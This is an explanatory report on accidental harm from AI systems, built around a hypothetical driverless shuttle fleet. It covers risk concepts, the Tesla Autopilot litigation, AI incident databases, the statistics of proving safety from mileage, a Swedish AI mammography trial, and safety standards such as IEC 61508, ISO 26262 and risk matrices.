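# Safeguards for AI systems likely to cause accidental harm

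## Accidental harm that can be expected

Accidental harm from an AI system is injury, death, damage to health or other serious loss to people or property that no developer, user or attacker intended. Driverless vehicles, diagnostic software, industrial robots and chatbots with very large numbers of users all work in settings where some such accidents will eventually happen. People who know the system can often predict what kind of accident will occur, but not when it will happen or who will be harmed. Engineers and regulators developed safeguards against such accidents over decades in older industries such as aviation, and are now adapting them to software that learns from data.

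A hypothetical fleet of fifty driverless shuttles illustrates these terms. The shuttles carry passengers along set routes through a mid-sized town, on streets they share with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Together they drive 2 million km a year, or 40,000 km each. No driver sits on board, but operators in a control room watch the shuttles and can guide one past an obstacle or order it to stop. The shuttles recognise people and vehicles using learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. Ordinary programmed software controls the doors.

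### Harm, hazard and risk

Suppose a shuttle's recognition software fails to detect people in dark clothing at dusk. The hazard is the state in which the shuttle is moving and cannot recognise someone in front of it. This state causes no harm on an empty street. If a woman steps onto a crossing and the shuttle breaks her leg, the harm is her broken leg.

Severity is how bad the harm is. The same collision might cause a bruise at 10 km/h and a death at 40 km/h. The risk lexicon of OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, refers to EU guidelines that divide severity into four grades, based partly on whether the victim can recover. Exposure is how many people the hazard can reach, and how often. It is high outside a school in the afternoon and close to zero on an industrial estate at night.

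Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. According to ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international safety standards, that probability depends on exposure, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Different measures act on different parts of the risk. If a self-driving vehicle sometimes fails to detect pedestrians, moving its route away from a school lowers exposure but doesn't improve detection. A speed limit of 20 km/h lowers severity and also gives pedestrians more time to get out of the way. Retraining the software, if it works, makes detection failures rarer.

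ISO/IEC use "hazard" more broadly, for any potential source of harm, so a heavy vehicle in motion would count on its own. The narrower meaning comes from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains that Leveson reserves the word for states the system should never be in. Designers can then turn each hazard into a requirement, such as "the shuttle must not exceed walking pace when its view is poor".

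ISO/IEC assume that every product carries some residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place. They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a fleet of AI systems can meet that definition and still hurt someone.

### Intended, unforeseeable and foreseeable harm

If a hacker steers a shuttle into a crowd, the harm is intended, though not by the company that built the shuttle. If a sinkhole opens under a shuttle on a road that surveyors had judged sound a month earlier, the harm is accidental and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. The harm to the woman on the crossing is accidental but foreseeable. The company did not know that she would be there, but it knew, or could have found out by testing, that its software misses some people at dusk. The chance of missing someone is small on each kilometre, but it adds up over 2 million kilometres.

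Foreseeable harm includes much of the harm that people cause by misusing a system. ISO/IEC ask designers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, teenagers will jump in front of a shuttle to make it brake, and passengers will hold the doors. Suppliers have long been tempted to treat such behaviour as someone else's fault. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past technological disasters, describes how factory owners and machine designers once blamed injuries on misuse by workers.

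*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings in which companies registered with the US securities regulator must warn investors of material risks. In 45% of the incidents, the company had already disclosed that type of risk. The share was 62% for failures of the system itself, a group in which the study includes security weaknesses, and 93% for Tesla's incidents of all types. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI, so these figures show only that companies foresaw a kind of accident, not the particular accident that occurred. A missing disclosure is even weaker evidence of what a company foresaw, because companies need only disclose what would matter to an investor.

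Harm is harder to classify as accidental or intentional when a developer knows of a defect and releases the product anyway. A jury considered this question after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and bent down to look for a phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

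In deciding before the trial whether the jury could award punitive damages against Tesla, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) held that a reasonable jury could find reckless disregard for human life. Florida law allows punitive damages for intentional misconduct, which requires actual knowledge that the conduct is wrong and that injury is highly probable, and for gross negligence, which means conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for the safety of others. After a fatal crash in 2016, federal accident investigators had recommended that Tesla confine Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla did not do so, although there was evidence that it could have.

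The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla maintains that the driver alone was to blame and denies that it showed reckless disregard. In July 2026, three state attorneys general asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026).

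A Florida appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in February 2025 in *Banner*, another Autopilot case. It found no sign that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver-assistance features were likely to kill or badly injure someone. Bloom responded that the record in *Banner* apparently lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, or that Tesla could have cured it.

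Nobody has suggested that Tesla wanted the Key Largo crash, so the harm was accidental in the sense defined above. Negligence and recklessness describe how badly a company dealt with harm that it could foresee. They affect blame and damages, but the harm is still an accident rather than an attack. A company is not reckless merely because it knows that accidents will happen. The shuttle company, like any bus company, can be nearly certain that its fleet will eventually injure somebody. It becomes reckless if it learns of a specific danger, has a workable remedy and consciously decides not to act.

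### Evidence from recorded incidents

For a wider view than single court cases, researchers turn to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used it to work out how AI systems come to cause harm. CSET had earlier classified more than 200 incidents, and Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from the patterns in them. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of systems that were not, and attacks on the systems themselves. The unintentional ones are these:

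- **AI failures.** The system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased output. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries.
- **Failures of human oversight.** The person who should catch the system's mistake misses it or goes along with it.
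- **Integration harm.** The system works as intended, but in a setting that it disrupts. Chicago's gunfire detectors led to about 70 police dispatches a day, and officers then reached emergency callers more slowly.

All three kinds of harm could occur with the shuttle fleet. A shuttle might fail to detect a pedestrian, and a remote operator might miss the error. Integration harm is easier to overlook in planning. For example, a shuttle that stops in every uncertain situation, as its designers intended, could block an ambulance.

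Because the earlier incidents were not a random selection, Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism, and most incidents were unintentional. In 48 cases, there was too little information to tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused a harmless one. Hoffmann treated intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and counted borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. This somewhat raises the share of incidents counted as unintentional.

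A bigger limit is that the database depends on press reports, so it overrepresents whatever catches journalists' attention. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm in particular goes underreported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the database's editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event", but still treats the counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. The counts also depend on how much work the editors do. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 incidents, reaching number 1618, and Atherton (2026) notes that some came from going back through older reporting. The figure of 89 in 200 is not an accident rate, because it doesn't account for how many systems were in use or how much they did.

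A tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify the whole database. About half of the incidents were caused intentionally, according to MIT's *Incident overview*. MIT's *Incident timeline* shows that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of accidents may not have fallen, however. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and a surge in deepfakes reduces the share of accidents even if their number stays the same.

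### Why learned components make accidents harder to rule out

An engineer can write a rule that the shuttle's doors must stay shut while the wheels turn, read the code that implements it and test it, but nobody can write an equally complete rule for recognising pedestrians, who may be carrying a ladder, wearing a carnival costume or crouching to tie a shoe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this a "specification bottleneck", because engineers can verify or monitor a system only against stated requirements, and those for learned systems are rarely complete. The system learns from training examples instead, which cover only some of the situations a complete rule would have to cover.

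Programmed software has a milder form of the same problem. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) points out that much of what people expect from any program stays unwritten, often because they are not aware of expecting it. Dobbe reports that Leveson traced nearly all serious software accidents over two decades to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. According to Shaw, generative AI also has a statistical foundation, which limits any assurance about its results to statements of probability. The same is true of a pedestrian detector. Habit is also part of the problem, since developers widely abandoned the traditional practice of setting requirements because they assumed that machine learning was entirely new, according to *Unsafe at any AUC*. Even though the shuttle company cannot define a pedestrian completely, it can still specify how fast a shuttle may pass a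 school.

A learned component's performance also depends on the data it receives in use. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes failures that begin when operating data drift away from the training data, and argues that safety assessments based on code or design documents suit such components poorly. The shuttle's software may be the same in January as it was in June and still perform worse in the first heavy snow. Engineers therefore define the operating conditions (places, times, users and circumstances) for which they design a system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) observes that an argument for the system's safety no longer guarantees anything outside those conditions.

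Software failures can also be hard to reproduce. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) stresses that these failures are systematic. They have causes that only a design change removes, unlike the wear on brake pads, which happens at rates engineers can measure. In large programs, those causes can depend on such fine details of timing and circumstance that the behaviour looks random. With a learned component, investigators might return to the same crossing the next evening, with the same coat, and watch the shuttle stop perfectly because the light is slightly different. They may find no faulty line of code, and a successful repeat of the test does not show that the fault is gone.

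### Safety as a property of the whole system

System safety, the field that Leveson helped to shape, treats making the detector as reliable as possible as useful but insufficient. Dobbe applies the field's lessons to AI, arguing that safety emerges from the machine, the people around it and the institutions that govern them, and that high reliability in a component is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A shuttle with a mediocre detector may hurt nobody if it never exceeds walking pace, while one with an excellent detector can still be involved in a fatal accident if the company schedules it for streets and hours that it never tested. Checking each component against its specification does not reveal what happens when the components interact.

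Dobbe cites accident investigations as evidence. In the 2016 crash that led to the recommendation to Tesla, a Model S on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. Investigators found that the car's system could not identify the crossing truck and that its design let the driver disengage for long stretches. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at a phone. Investigators named the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Leveson adds that systems tend to drift towards higher risk over time, especially under pressure to cut costs. In the shuttle fleet, one remote operator might watch five vehicles in the first year and fifteen in the third, with no change to the software.

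These cases show convincingly that accidents have causes outside the algorithm. They are weaker evidence that system-safety methods prevent accidents, since the chapter does not compare projects that used the methods with projects that did not. Dobbe also concedes that the flexibility of AI systems makes the methods hard to apply. Leveson's doubts about expressing safety as a probability are hard to reconcile with the need to know how often harm will occur. The fleet's owners need that rate to judge how much protection the service requires, and a hazard analysis to decide where to put it.

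They have four main safeguards to choose from, which cover different parts of the system:

- Safe design, guided by published engineering standards, removes hazards or limits their effects before the first passenger boards, for instance by capping speed.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the fleet is safe enough for these routes and conditions.
- Post-deployment monitoring collects and analyses data from the shuttles in service, with rules for what the company must do when, say, near misses become more frequent.
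- Operator training prepares the people in the control room to notice when a shuttle is going wrong and to step in correctly.

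## Estimating how likely harm is

How much protection the shuttles need depends on how often they will hurt someone. Suppose a failure injures or kills someone once every million kilometres the fleet drives. That rate means very different likelihoods of harm for a passenger, a resident of the town and the company.

### Per trip, per person and per fleet

The chance of a harmful failure on a 5 km trip is 1 in 200,000. A commuter who made two such trips every day would ride for more than 270 years, on average, before experiencing one.

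The likelihood per person exposed also covers people who never ride the shuttles. If each failure harms one person, and 20,000 people use the shuttles or share the streets with them, the average person in this group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury each year. A child who crosses the route on foot twice a day has a higher chance than someone who drives along it once a month.

The fleet drives 2 million km a year, so the company should expect two harmful events a year. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of a year with none is e⁻², or about 14%, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. Over five years, the chance of avoiding harm falls to about 1 in 22,000. Each trip is still very safe, even though the company should expect an injury this year.

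*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a critical aircraft system have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement looks less extreme when multiplied across a fleet's lifetime. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a thirty-year life would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft probably carries many such systems.

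The number of accidents can also rise even as each vehicle becomes safer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that driverless vehicles on US public roads had 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Together they drove 3.3 times as far in 2025, so the total number of incidents nearly doubled. The mileage is a rough extrapolation from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, and from estimates of its market share.

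Rates also depend heavily on which events researchers count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports a mean of 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, using the AI Incident Database. That count includes near misses and software anomalies that police would not record. The paper also divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone. Anyone quoting a rate per million miles therefore needs to say which events and miles it covers.

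### What a year without accidents shows

The rate of one failure per million kilometres is an assumption. The company could check it by running the service for a year and counting harmful failures. Suppose there are none.

If n trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If each trial has a probability p of producing an event, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

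If each kilometre counts as a trial, one year without a harmful failure gives the shuttles an upper bound of 3 divided by 2 million, or 1.5 harmful failures per million km. This is above the assumed rate of 1, so a year without a harmful failure cannot exclude that rate. A fleet that did have one harmful failure per million km would still have none in about one year out of seven. The company would need eighteen months without a harmful failure to bring the bound down to 1. A single harmful failure in the first year would instead raise the bound to about 2.4.

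Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a system with a rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the fleet's true rate is below 1.5. To estimate that probability, an assessor must also judge how likely a rate that low was before the test began.

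Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion should, after any period without failure, give even odds on a second period of the same length without failure. After the shuttle company's clean year, this observer should see only a 50% chance of another.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the rule of three requires far longer distances. Human-driven traffic in the US kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. To show that it is no worse, a driverless fleet must cover about 250 million miles without a death, which would take the fifty shuttles 200 years.

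Kalra and Paddock made this argument widely known in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated a distance of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover it.

A record with no deaths is the most favourable case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% better than human drivers with an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

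| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish that a car is safe before the public uses it.

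The table also includes an easier option, counting crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the study on a mailing list for safety engineers. Bishop read the RAND graph as showing that about 1 million miles would then be enough. Seat belts and airbags prevent many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. Thomas (2016) replied that the comparison holds only if the driverless cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

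Bishop's proposal also relies on crashes being about as severe with software in control as with a human driver. A fleet that had very few minor crashes but occasionally failed to brake at all would have a low crash rate despite a high death rate. Even so, crash counts can reveal a poor system within months, long before death counts could.

Fleets can now cover the distances that looked impossible in 2016. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Passing 250 million miles does not by itself establish the fatality rate, because the rule of three applies only if there were no deaths. The miles must also resemble the driving the company makes claims about. Waymo has compared its crash rates with human benchmarks for surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports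 that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led Californian regulators to intervene.

### Why each update weakens the evidence

All these calculations assume that the vehicle stays the same. If the shuttle company installs new software every three months, each version drives only 500,000 km. A quarter without a harmful failure then gives an upper bound of 6 harmful failures per million km, four times the bound for a full year on one version.

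*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software. The reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an attempt to repair one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one may be. Engineers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the software for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure. In some large systems, each further repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining a learned component carries the same danger. For example, training the shuttle's detector on more images taken at dusk may also change what it recognises at noon.

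Discarding the evidence from every earlier kilometre would be wasteful if the change is small. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much of that evidence still applies. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method fills the gaps with the least favourable assumptions that fit those beliefs.

Assessors might be 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The worst assumption about the remaining 10% is that the car is slightly less safe than human drivers, because such a car is hard to tell from a good one. It would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so driving that far without one would cut the assessors' doubt from 10% to about 5%. They could then claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Assessors who start with only 10% confidence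 that the car is a hundred times safer would need 476 million miles without a death, well above the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Now the company updates the car after those 69 million miles. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no further driving. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, they need about 170 million, more than the first version needed in total. This is because they had strong reasons to think that the first version met a very demanding target, but believe only that the second is probably no worse than the first. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

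These savings depend on justifying the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that stop the vehicle without machine learning, since engineers can verify those by conventional means. The shuttle company could make a similar case for a speed limiter but would struggle to make one for the pedestrian detector.

Later methods tie the size of a deployment to the evidence that it is safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes one in which a company starts with limited operation and expands as it accumulates safe driving. If the company's first estimate is wrong, fewer people are exposed before it finds out.

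### Simulation, near misses and expert judgement

Developers can test a vehicle over far more miles in simulation than on roads. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The shuttle company could simulate a thousand pedestrians in dark coats using a crossing in an afternoon. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The remaining doubt is about the test itself, including whether it correctly identifies failures. If the shuttle never hits a simulated pedestrian, the reason may be that all the simulated pedestrians walk at a steady pace and look before they cross.

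Engineers also use simulation to work out what would have happened on a real journey. Suppose a runtime monitor, a separate part that checks the shuttle while it drives, triggers emergency braking and nobody is hurt. As Salako and Muhammad point out, this does not show that the braking was necessary. To find out, engineers must simulate the journey without the braking and model how other road users would have reacted, and they may still not get a definite answer.

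Precursor events, such as near misses, cause no harm but share causes with events that do. They are useful because they are common. If the shuttles had a hundred near misses for every harmful failure, the company would record about 200 a year, enough to estimate their rate to within about 14%. To convert that into an injury rate, the company would need to know the ratio of near misses to injuries, and an update could change that ratio by removing the mild near misses and leaving the dangerous ones.

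Developers of driverless cars have long reported disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, and these could help estimate how likely harm is. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts of disengagements useful for planning but reject them as a direct basis for safety decisions. Disengagements may become rarer because the software has improved, or because the routes have become easier or the drivers trust the software more.

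Records must also distinguish between kinds of error. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are false alarms and two are missed dangers. An assessor who saw only "four errors" in the log could not tell whether all four were missed dangers. On a shuttle, a false alarm usually causes a needless stop, while a missed danger can cause a collision. Salako and Muhammad show that assessments based on such records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

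Where data are lacking, assessors rely on expert judgement, most often by analogy with earlier projects. Littlewood and Strigini show that such analogies can support little confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure, even on the generous assumption that the new project resembles the old ones. In their 2011 article, they complained that engineers had collected little hard evidence on whether recommended practices make software more reliable.

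Ignoring such judgement altogether would be unrealistic too. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message from December 2025, a co-author of the study by Zhao and colleagues objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Any developer would take many precautions that give some confidence in a vehicle before it reaches the road. The co-author adds that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on that prior confidence.

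### A randomised trial in breast screening

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to either a new method or ordinary practice, so the comparison group shows how much harm would have occurred without the new method. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial. The researchers divided 105,934 women equally between two groups and excluded 19 from the analysis.

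In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for them. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so its results do not show how the software would perform alone.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared, so the higher detection rate did not come with more false alarms. The medical reference service epocrates gives a p-value of 0.031 for the difference in detection, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

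Detection is only an indirect measure of harm, because some of the extra cancers detected might never have become dangerous. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as breast cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

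That is a reduction of 12%, but it rests on few cases, roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers among about 53,000 women in each group. A standard approximation for counts of this size gives a 95% interval from about 35% fewer interval cancers to about 18% more. The trial therefore does not establish that AI reduces missed cancers. The researchers designed it to test for non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the screening met that standard.

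This is much better evidence than a simulation or an expert's forecast because it compares actual missed cancers in similar groups of women. It also shows how many people a trial needs when harm is rare. Suppose human-driven minibuses on the shuttle routes would cause four harmful events a year and the shuttles cause two. A trial that ran both services over equal distances would need about twelve years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

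### Assuming that the software will fail

Medical device makers can avoid part of this problem by not estimating how likely software is to fail when they decide how rigorously to develop it. Under IEC 62304, their main software standard, they must assume that the probability of failure is 1 and grade the software into one of three classes by the consequences. According to LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, class A software cannot cause injury, class B software can cause non-serious injury, and class C software can cause death or serious injury.

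Under this approach, the shuttles' door-control software would be in class C, because a door that opens at 30 km/h could kill a passenger. The pedestrian detector would also be in class C, while the software for the next-stop screen would probably be in class A. The company could assign these classes without knowing how often the doors malfunction.

According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, a 2015 amendment confined the assumption to choosing the safety class. The standard does not state that all software fails all the time. IEC's *Medical device software*, the text of that amendment, makes the classification partly risk-based, so protection outside the software, such as a mechanical lock on the door, can lower the class.

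The case for the assumption follows from the limits of testing. Developers should not be allowed to skip safeguards by claiming a failure rate of one in a billion that they cannot demonstrate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, because the available methods did not produce results that deserve confidence. Severity is easier to judge, since engineers can know that a collision at 40 km/h can kill without knowing how often the detector misses a pedestrian.

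The main objection is that the assumption treats software that fails every day the same as software that fails once a century. It also ignores exposure, so a fleet of five shuttles and a fleet of fifty would receive the same class, although the larger fleet can expect ten times as many accidents. A company that relied on severity alone could not tell whether an update had made its fleet safer. The Johner Institute recommends estimating the actual probability of software defects and basing the risk on that.

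Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities for a related reason. Engineers who reject them still disagree about which development practices work best, and they can settle that disagreement only by asking which practices lead to fewer accidents. Even a very uncertain estimate is useful, because it shows before the system enters service how little anyone knows.

Under British nuclear regulators' guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini describe, nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its developers believe it to be. A plant that needs more protection must get it from separate safeguards. The shuttle company could set a similar limit on the failure rate it assumes for its pedestrian detector, and rely on low speeds and an independent braking system for further protection. It would still need to estimate the whole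 fleet's collision rate to decide how many shuttles to run, because the severity of a collision is the same whether the fleet has one a year or twenty.

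## How an estimate of risk becomes a duty to add safeguards

The shuttle company, which expects two harmful failures a year, has a duty to act on that estimate only if a rule creates one. Such a rule, called a trigger, requires extra safeguards for systems above some level of risk or of some kind. Engineers have written triggers into their standards for decades, and they start by asking what happens if a function fails. Laws on AI are newer and more often start from what a system is for.

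### Failure rates and integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, turns a risk estimate into an integrity level, a grade of required engineering rigour. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would happen without protection and decide how rare it must become. The ratio of these two frequencies determines how reliable the protection must be. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would reach bursting point once every ten years, and the owner will accept a burst once every 5,000 years. The relief system can therefore fail in at most one emergency in 500, which corresponds to integrity level 2.

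| Level | Protection needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Protection needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

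A shuttle needs its brakes all day, so the right-hand column applies. At an average of 20 km/h, one harmful failure per million kilometres is one every 50,000 hours, which is twice the highest rate that level 1 allows.

The failure rates in the table cover random hardware faults, such as a relay that wears out. Software faults are systematic, so the level instead determines how software developers must work, including how strictly they must review code and how much of it their tests must cover. The standard assumes that stricter methods produce correspondingly safer software. Engineers have collected little hard evidence for that, as Littlewood and Strigini complained.

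Aviation regulators first classify failures by severity. A failure is "catastrophic" if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board. Designers of large airliners must show that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, and that each kind of catastrophic failure will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million flight hours for "hazardous" failures and once in 100,000 for "major" ones.

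European guidance explains the figure of one in a billion. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators guessed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them. An aircraft with a thousand such failures could meet every individual target and still crash ten times too often, and a designer who splits one failure into several narrower ones gets a separate allowance for each.

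Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, developers must meet 71 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic and 26 if it would be minor. Regulators set no failure rate for the software.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers grade each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability under ISO 26262, a standard derived from IEC 61508. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries likely to kill. Exposure runs from E1 to E4, where E4 means a situation that takes up more than about a tenth of driving time. Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

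The three grades together give a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Adding up their digits is a shortcut for reading the standard's table. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

Suppose a shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian. The collision could kill (S3), the shuttles spend most of their time on streets with pedestrians (E4), and nobody on board can intervene (C3). The total is 10, so the braking function needs level D. If the company puts an attendant with a stop button on each shuttle and assumes the attendant can usually stop it in time, controllability becomes C2 and the level falls to C. If the company assumed the attendant would succeed 99% of the time, the level would be B.

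At level D, random hardware faults may disable the brakes less than once in 100 million hours, while level C allows a rate ten times higher. The company qualified for the looser limit by making an assumption about the attendant. At 30 km/h, a shuttle covers more than 8 metres a second. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, the attendant has less than two seconds to notice that the shuttle is not braking, press the button and bring it to a halt. Since the shuttle has braked by itself on every previous trip, the attendant may well wait for it to do so again. Supporting a figure of 90% would require a test with attendants who had already been riding for hours without incident.

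The exposure grade is also open to manipulation. If the company defined the situation as "a pedestrian in dark clothing on a crossing at dusk", it might claim E2, which would lower the level from D to B. ISO 26262 forbids descriptions so detailed that they lower the level inappropriately, but someone still has to judge what is inappropriate. The standard covers only malfunctions. A detector that works as built but still misses someone falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

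### What risk matrices get wrong

Many organisations simplify the judgement further with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a band of likelihood with a band of severity to give a rating. The US Department of Defense uses this one, from its system-safety standard MIL-STD-882E:

| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic: death, or a loss of $10 million or more | Critical: $1 million to $10 million | Marginal: $100,000 to $1 million | Negligible: under $100,000 |
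|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard also describes injuries for the middle columns. The rating determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

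The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the best-known objections in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, published in 2008. One is that a matrix can rank a small risk above a large one. On the Pentagon's matrix, a fault with a 9 in 10,000 chance of causing a $9 million loss is remote and critical, so it gets a Medium rating. Its expected loss is $8,100. A fault with a 2 in a million chance of causing a $10 million loss is remote and catastrophic, so it gets a Serious rating, although its expected loss is only $20. A manager who followed the ratings would deal with the second fault first, even though its expected loss is about 400 times smaller.

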